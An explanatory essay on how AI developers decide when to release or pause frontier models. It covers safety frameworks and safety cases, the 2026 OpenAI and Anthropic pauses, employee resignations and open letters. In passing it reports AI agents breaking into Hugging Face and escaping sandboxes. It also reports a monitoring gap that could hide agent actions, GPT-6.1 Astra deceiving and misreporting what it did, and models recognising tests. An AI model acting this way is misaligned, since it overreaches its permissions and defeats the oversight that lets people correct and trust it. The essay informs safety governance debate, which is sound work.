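In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders of the position have this kind of decision in mind, since a company can only hold back a powerful model if it has one. According to the summary of Qureshi's interview with Sun, Mythos also "woke the government up" to the risks AI poses to society.

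OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example when it restricted Astra's cyber functions in September, but it had been giving selected partners early access since GPT-2, so the similarity is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. The strategy also has drawbacks. Anthropic had to build Mythos, a dangerous model, before it could show restraint with it, and by announcing Mythos it showed rivals that such a model was possible.

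### Signs that Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic's approach to releases has changed since 2022. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls talking to Amodei that October and getting the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees have since described this as a priority at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of rival models, and it now competes directly for the lead.

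None of this shows how much slower the field would have moved without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google would still have competed with each other, and investors might have given the same money to another start-up. But even defenders of the company accept that it speeds up the field somewhat. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, mainly because fewer people would work on capabilities. All else equal, he would welcome slower progress, but he thinks their absence would do harm overall.

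He gave no figure for "slightly", and his estimate is hard to reconcile with the importance Sun attaches to scarce talent. If a few careful people greatly influence how companies build AI, they may also greatly influence how fast it is built.

### The claim that safety research does net harm

Some critics think even safety researchers should not work for AI developers. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* gives four reasons. First, safety researchers cannot catch up while their colleagues keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Second, methods for inspecting and aligning models also help turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Third, managers under competitive pressure can move researchers to work they never agreed to do. Fourth,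 visible safety work helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which Ellen calls safety-washing.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the second point in a 2023 essay, acknowledging that training models on human ratings made them more valuable. But it maintains that this was real safety research, and says it could not have developed Constitutional AI without that method. Constitutional AI trains a model partly on feedback from another AI applying written principles. Anthropic also hopes that commercially useful safety work will encourage rivals to invest in more of it. Ellen and Anthropic could both be right, since the same technique can make each model safer and bring the next one to market sooner.

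Commenters answered the point about safety-washing with the replacement argument, that the company would do it anyway, only slightly less effectively. Ellen replied that this treats the decision as an individual one, and that if career advice organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that something was wrong. Ellen would rather see less talented people take the jobs than have careful people lend the companies their approval. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which lists such jobs, disagreed, saying that working at a leading developer, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

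The replacement argument is weakest against a coordinated boycott, because it assumes that everyone else's choices stay fixed. But a boycott would have to include enough of the people whom companies struggle to replace, and Karnofsky's objection that many capable engineers do not share the fears behind it also applies here. A researcher who is reassigned can refuse and resign, but the company still benefits from the work already done. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, came to reject the case for building AI in order to influence it.

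### How a mission affects judgement

A company's mission affects who applies. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety. Many like-minded people have made the same choice, and he worries about groupthink and about so much of the field's talent depending on one company. People who think it is wrong to build advanced AI at all are unlikely to apply, so most of the staff who judge a release have already accepted that their employer should be at the frontier.

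Some people who join for reasons other than concern also accept that premise. Sun told Qureshi that researchers at frontier developers gave her several reasons for building technology they thought might cause mass unemployment or worse. Some were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, some thought its arrival was inevitable, and some wanted to secure their own future before AI left other people without work. Because her interviews were off the record, nobody else can check how common each motive is. But they show that people who believe AI will arrive anyway can have very different attitudes to risk.

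Daily life inside the company may then strengthen the beliefs people brought with them. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post thought that social surroundings, a secure high-status job and the appeal of being an insider put more pressure on their judgement than their shares did. Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who hold other views, though he does not want to rule out being persuaded by his colleagues.

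A mission also gives staff grounds to object. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to delay a launch can appeal to the company's stated purpose, while an engineer at a company that exists only to make money has to argue that the delay is good for business. Carlsmith describes Anthropic's purpose as roughly doing what is best for the world about AI, and says it is in some sense part of every employee's job to make sure the company does not increase the risk of catastrophe.

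Managers can appeal to the same purpose in favour of the launch. They can argue that if the company falls behind, it will lose influence and less careful developers will shape the technology. This reasoning can justify almost any release, because falling behind always reduces the company's influence somewhat and the benefits of keeping that influence always lie in the future. The influence is worth little unless the company at some point uses it in a way that does real harm to its own interests. Carlsmith is wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing when that would seriously damage its business. He thinks it may at some point be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

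Staff could guard against this reasoning by deciding in advance what would make them stop. In an interview passage that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said he could not name a level of capability at which he would stop. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would decide based on whether a pause would lead governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh.

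## The case for fixed conditions before release

People who favour fixed conditions want developers to write down in advance which test results would hold back a model and which safeguards would allow its release. Karnofsky would decide whether to stop once worrying evidence had arrived, which they think is too late.

The case for fixed conditions starts with the last days before a launch. By then the company may have promised a date, and everyone on the team can see the consequences of a delay. A borderline test result usually has at least one harmless explanation. Perhaps the test was badly designed, or the testers had switched off a safeguard that customers will have. Even honest people can prefer that explanation. If they had set the pass mark six months earlier, they would not have known which mark would favor a launch.

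A written condition also changes what an engineer who wants a delay has to prove. The engineer only has to show that the model failed a test or that a safeguard is unfinished. Without the condition, the engineer must persuade executives that the model is dangerous, which is the burden Brundage feared OpenAI was placing on its staff.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as aviation did, because some harms could be irreversible and a model's abilities can improve before anyone has built safeguards for them. They recommend that each company first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then set paired thresholds, so that when a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another. If the company can't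 achieve that protection, it should pause. Stating the acceptable risk publicly also helps outsiders notice if the company later accepts more.

Under fixed conditions, a developer can release a model as soon as its safeguards are ready, so the conditions do not set the length of a delay. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

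### How a safety case works

A safety framework covers every frontier model a company builds, so someone still has to show that a particular model meets it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases emerged after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Before then, developers in industries such as energy and transport mostly showed that a design followed the rules, which critics argued gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

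Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. It has four parts:

- The scope describes the model, its users and its safeguards, including an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff.
- The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
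- The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below a series of capability limits.
- The evidence includes test results, experts' advice on where to set the limits, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and forecasts of how much users could improve it after release.

The sketch is only an illustration, but when the objective is this strict, the argument matters as much as the evidence. No test could confirm the objective directly. After *n* years without a disaster, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so confirming a yearly risk of one in ten million that way would take around 30 million years. The developer has to argue instead from what the model can and cannot do, and it takes expert judgement to get from "it could not help with a bioweapon in our tests" to "one in ten million".

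The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and the people making the decision see the result. Everyone assumes the model is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the argument must be "defensible". The argument must also justify the framework itself, because a company could follow its own policy exactly and still release a dangerous model if it had set the threshold in the wrong place.

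Safety cases are partly in tension with fixed conditions. Buhl and colleagues think very specific promises may be unsuitable for future models, because nobody understands those models well yet and safeguards are changing quickly. A safety case would let a company instead promise an outcome, such as safeguards that prevent unacceptable risk, and argue later that it had achieved it. That leaves some of the judgement until the weeks before launch. A company can limit the problem by fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance and leaving only the methods open.

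Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

Deadlines may make it harder for staff to understand a system before they approve its release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but staff now have less time to examine a case, and an AI may have drafted parts of it. The paper proposes that whoever approves a release should sign a statement that they understand enough to decide, and list what they don't understand. Tests would check whether that person can explain the case, reason from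 it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on a real decision-maker.

In November 2026 OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, and that requirements like these slow its releases.

### When the result is ambiguous

Conditions are easiest to apply when a model is clearly above or below a threshold. Near the threshold, staff have to look for better evidence and decide how to treat the model in the meantime.

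When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that crossed its lower weapons threshold, which then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. The safeguards included classifiers that blocked help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

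OpenAI used similar reasoning about GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

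Both companies acted before they had proof of danger, and a simple calculation shows why that can make sense. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected damage if it has and nobody takes precautions, and *C* the cost of precautions that would prevent the damage. The precautions are worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is a hundred times *C*, staff should act once *p* exceeds 1%. Staff at either company are unlikely to know these figures accurately, but when the possible damage is very large, they should act before a crossing becomes probable.

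Anthropic had its safeguards ready and could release Opus 4 with them, but OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before it could release Astra. Astra was also dangerous inside the company, so OpenAI restricted its own researchers' work with the model as well as future customers' access.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI staff therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

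OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical. The company had already treated it as Critical for 25 days, when that was only a possibility, and judging by its own evidence, this was the right decision.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had begun restricting its research before it knew how capable Astra was. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August it added stricter rules for Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet comply.

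On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold. According to Axios, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". People who favour fixed conditions would object to the words "if we felt", because they leave the decision to executives' judgement at the time.

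On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Four days earlier, it had said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both statements can be true, because a company can pause its riskiest experiments while it continues to train its best models.

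OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in stages on 3 September. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its framework. Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up the model's refusals, but OpenAI does not state a minimum score that Astra had to reach.

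OpenAI also ran tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of them and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Both findings may be correct, because the tests measured different behaviour, but they show how much a judgement that safeguards are sufficient can depend on who designs the test.

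Another pause followed on 20 September, when the research model that had reached the internet during training set off an alarm. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

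Outsiders could not fully check those repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

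On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety and alignment involved "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but the persistence that helps a model finish can also lead it to exceed its limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline while continuing to refine the underlying model (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

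Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but in the remarks the press quoted, did not say where the bar was or when OpenAI had set it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company applied a fixed condition or made a good decision without one.

In its accounts, OpenAI credits internal tests, expert assessments and automated monitors with finding the problems. It does not name the engineers who first raised them or describe any argument over what to do. The company has also not given a total cost for the delays. In August it referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It warned customers that false alarms could interrupt legitimate tasks. Delay also benefited the company. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit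 Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

### Rewriting the conditions

The main criticism of fixed conditions is that the companies write them and can rewrite them when they become expensive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, the company replaced its promise to pause with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is the same reasoning used to justify building AI in order to influence it. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, since it already had competitors when it made the original promise.

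OpenAI included its own exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The logic is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

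If several companies have such a clause, each may relax its rules when a rival does, so a single careless release can loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, but that minimum falls if the rival's standards fall. Its promise to announce any adjustment is more useful, because staff and outsiders would at least know that the rules had changed. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

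Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the 2025 revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic at AI Lab Watch thought the new version was better organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

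Companies can also rewrite conditions to make them stricter. When OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, it said it was revising its framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were hypothetical. OpenAI wanted to extend its safeguards across training as well as deployment, and it had already expanded its monitoring. When Astra reached the framework's highest cyber threshold that summer, OpenAI paused work and delayed the model instead of first raising the threshold, which counts against the strongest version of the criticism.

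Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks whose commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They want companies to publish a log of each change and the reason for it, since outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat. A company could still lower its standards, but its executives would have to explain the decision to their own engineers.

### How independent reviewers score the frameworks

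Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores and quoted the supporting text. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that adopted, for every criterion, the best practice found among the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median.

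| What the criteria cover | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The low scores for risk analysis are the most relevant to fixed conditions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance may also be the easiest area to improve, because companies can copy arrangements from other industries without waiting for new research.

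The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They took their standard from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this one. They published in 2025, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not apply to the policy the company adopted in February 2026.

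A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers that policy. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence from before 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and not all of them graded every subject. The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the panel. It took its criteria for this category, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, so the two assessments are not independent. Both came too early to cover the pauses.

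The panel gave Anthropic the top grade for the detail of its definitions, thresholds and accountability, even though one reviewer said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A detailed policy can still allow the company to proceed. Reviewers raised the same concern about authority at other companies. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

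The law adds some force, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Because the fine applies only to promises a company has made, it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

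## The case for slowing down or stopping

Release conditions apply to one model at a time, but some technical staff think the danger is how fast developers build each new model. No launch date or safeguard for the current model would satisfy them, because they want more time before the next one exists.

Staff who favor slowing down or stopping disagree about who should act. Some want developers to agree on a common pace, preferably with governments enforcing it. Others want their own employer to stop even if nobody else does, and a few decide to leave the industry. An objection that works against one proposal may not apply to the others.

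In September 2026, staff at several developers urged their executives to pause until the technology had proper safeguards, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees, six of whom described these appeals. A few people posted publicly under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Both posted in the week that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned.

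### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years as a pre-training researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure around it, stressing that he had not called it fake. Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. His argument challenges the reasoning that keeps many careful people in these jobs. If staff at OpenAI and Anthropic each continue because of the other company, each company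 gives the other a reason to race. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on an interview Coxon gave to Axios the day after his announcement. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any shares vested, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned OpenAI shares, which could lose value if the whole industry slowed down.

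Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He could still consistently call the company irresponsible if he thinks the race itself is irresponsible, however carefully Anthropic takes each step. But his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic skipped a test or released a model too early. He was a pre-training researcher who had been at the company for four months, and he had probably seen only part of how it makes those decisions.

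His testimony is more useful on what the work is like. He told Mills that models that know when they are being tested are "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. He also thought his colleagues sometimes feared rivals too much, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. He told the New York Times that leaving was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped.

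Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

Hubinger's estimate of 10% is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly over ten years. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for a single model allowed a yearly risk of one in ten million, and for a much smaller disaster. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger was giving a personal estimate for AI as a whole. But they differ by a factor of about 100,000, and anyone who accepts his estimate will find it hard to believe that better-run launches are enough. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the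 danger but did not see it as a reason to leave, and he did not resign.

A researcher who resigns withdraws only their own work. Anthropic can hire another pre-training researcher, as the replacement argument predicts, though finding one may take time and the new hire may not be as good. But a person can refuse to take part in a gamble without claiming that the refusal will stop it. Coxon's departure also did more than remove one researcher, because his posts reached over 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

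### A halt by one company

Anthropic has argued that if one developer paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the world needs (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

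A company that halts loses its lead only if the halt lasts longer than the lead, which nobody can measure precisely. If it is four months ahead and stops for two, it is still ahead when it resumes. Amodei also concedes that a company can still draw others towards better practices when it is not in front, though less powerfully. So the argument about losing the lead is stronger against an open-ended halt than against a short one.

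Companies have already taken short pauses. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Six weeks is short compared with the years that alignment research may need. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a September meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival developers, according to two attendees who spoke to the New York Times. Staff who want their employer to stop alone are asking for more than a joint slowdown.

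People who argue for a halt also have to say what would end it. A company that stops until it has fixed a particular security flaw knows when to start again, but one that stops until somebody has solved alignment for superintelligence may never resume. Its staff may also have to do the remaining research without new frontier models to study.

### The July letter

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the American government to back an international effort to develop technical and political tools that would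 let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

The signatories asked for tools for slowing down but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Mowshowitz made this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and thought the wording was deliberate. People could sign whether they wanted a slowdown that week or thought one might be necessary in several years. Some coverage missed the distinction, including Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option to slow down, but it doesn't show how many want to slow down now or how many would accept a halt.

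One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day after publication. They worked at nearly a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Several were senior, so the letter was not a protest by engineers against their managers. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab.

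Signatories gave different reasons in comments attached to the letter. Shantanu Jain, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if humanity would be better off otherwise, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Karnofsky doubts. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

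OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. An endorsement like this is easy for a company to make because it isn't binding. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

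### What Amodei and Pachocki would restrict

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

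He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared it to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models show deception and other faults that researchers can investigate, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Developers would use the time for alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and running their operations more carefully.

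Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they examine its training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
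- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The evaluators would make it harder for a company to break a promise to slow down, but they would not slow anything by themselves. His November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk was unacceptable. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human oversight.

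These rules would restrict companies much less than Coxon wanted. A company could still train and sell larger models as long as it passed the checks and kept people in charge of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

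Pachocki warned in early September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November he suggested a way to measure how far a developer had gone. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his proposal, which uses perplexity, a measure of how well a pre-trained model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

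To calculate it, researchers show the model text kept out of its training and record the probability *p* it gave to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, so a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The figures below come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, and the perplexities assume natural logarithms.

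| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set another limit. He fears that AI could make a rapid series of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring would not keep up.

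This is a fixed condition like those discussed earlier, but it applies to the whole industry and to development instead of release. It is more definite than Amodei's call for balance, but Pachocki did not set a first numerical limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

A perplexity limit would also miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges makes models far more capable without improving their score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop near GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built most of what followed. The "other measurements" would have to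 capture these gains, but Pachocki doesn't specify them.

Developers also train and test on different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow ever larger jumps. Even so, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

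### Which objections apply

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned. Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. He supports restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, and protecting models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

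However, chip restrictions make his third step harder, because he wants China's cooperation while arguing for holding China back. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay an attempt to preserve American monopoly. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

The objection about China is strongest against an open-ended halt by American companies. A shared pace that uses up only part of their lead is easier to defend, although it depends on an estimate of that lead. The July letter called for an international effort in an attempt to meet this objection. The objection has little force against one person's resignation, because a single researcher's departure will not decide which country leads.

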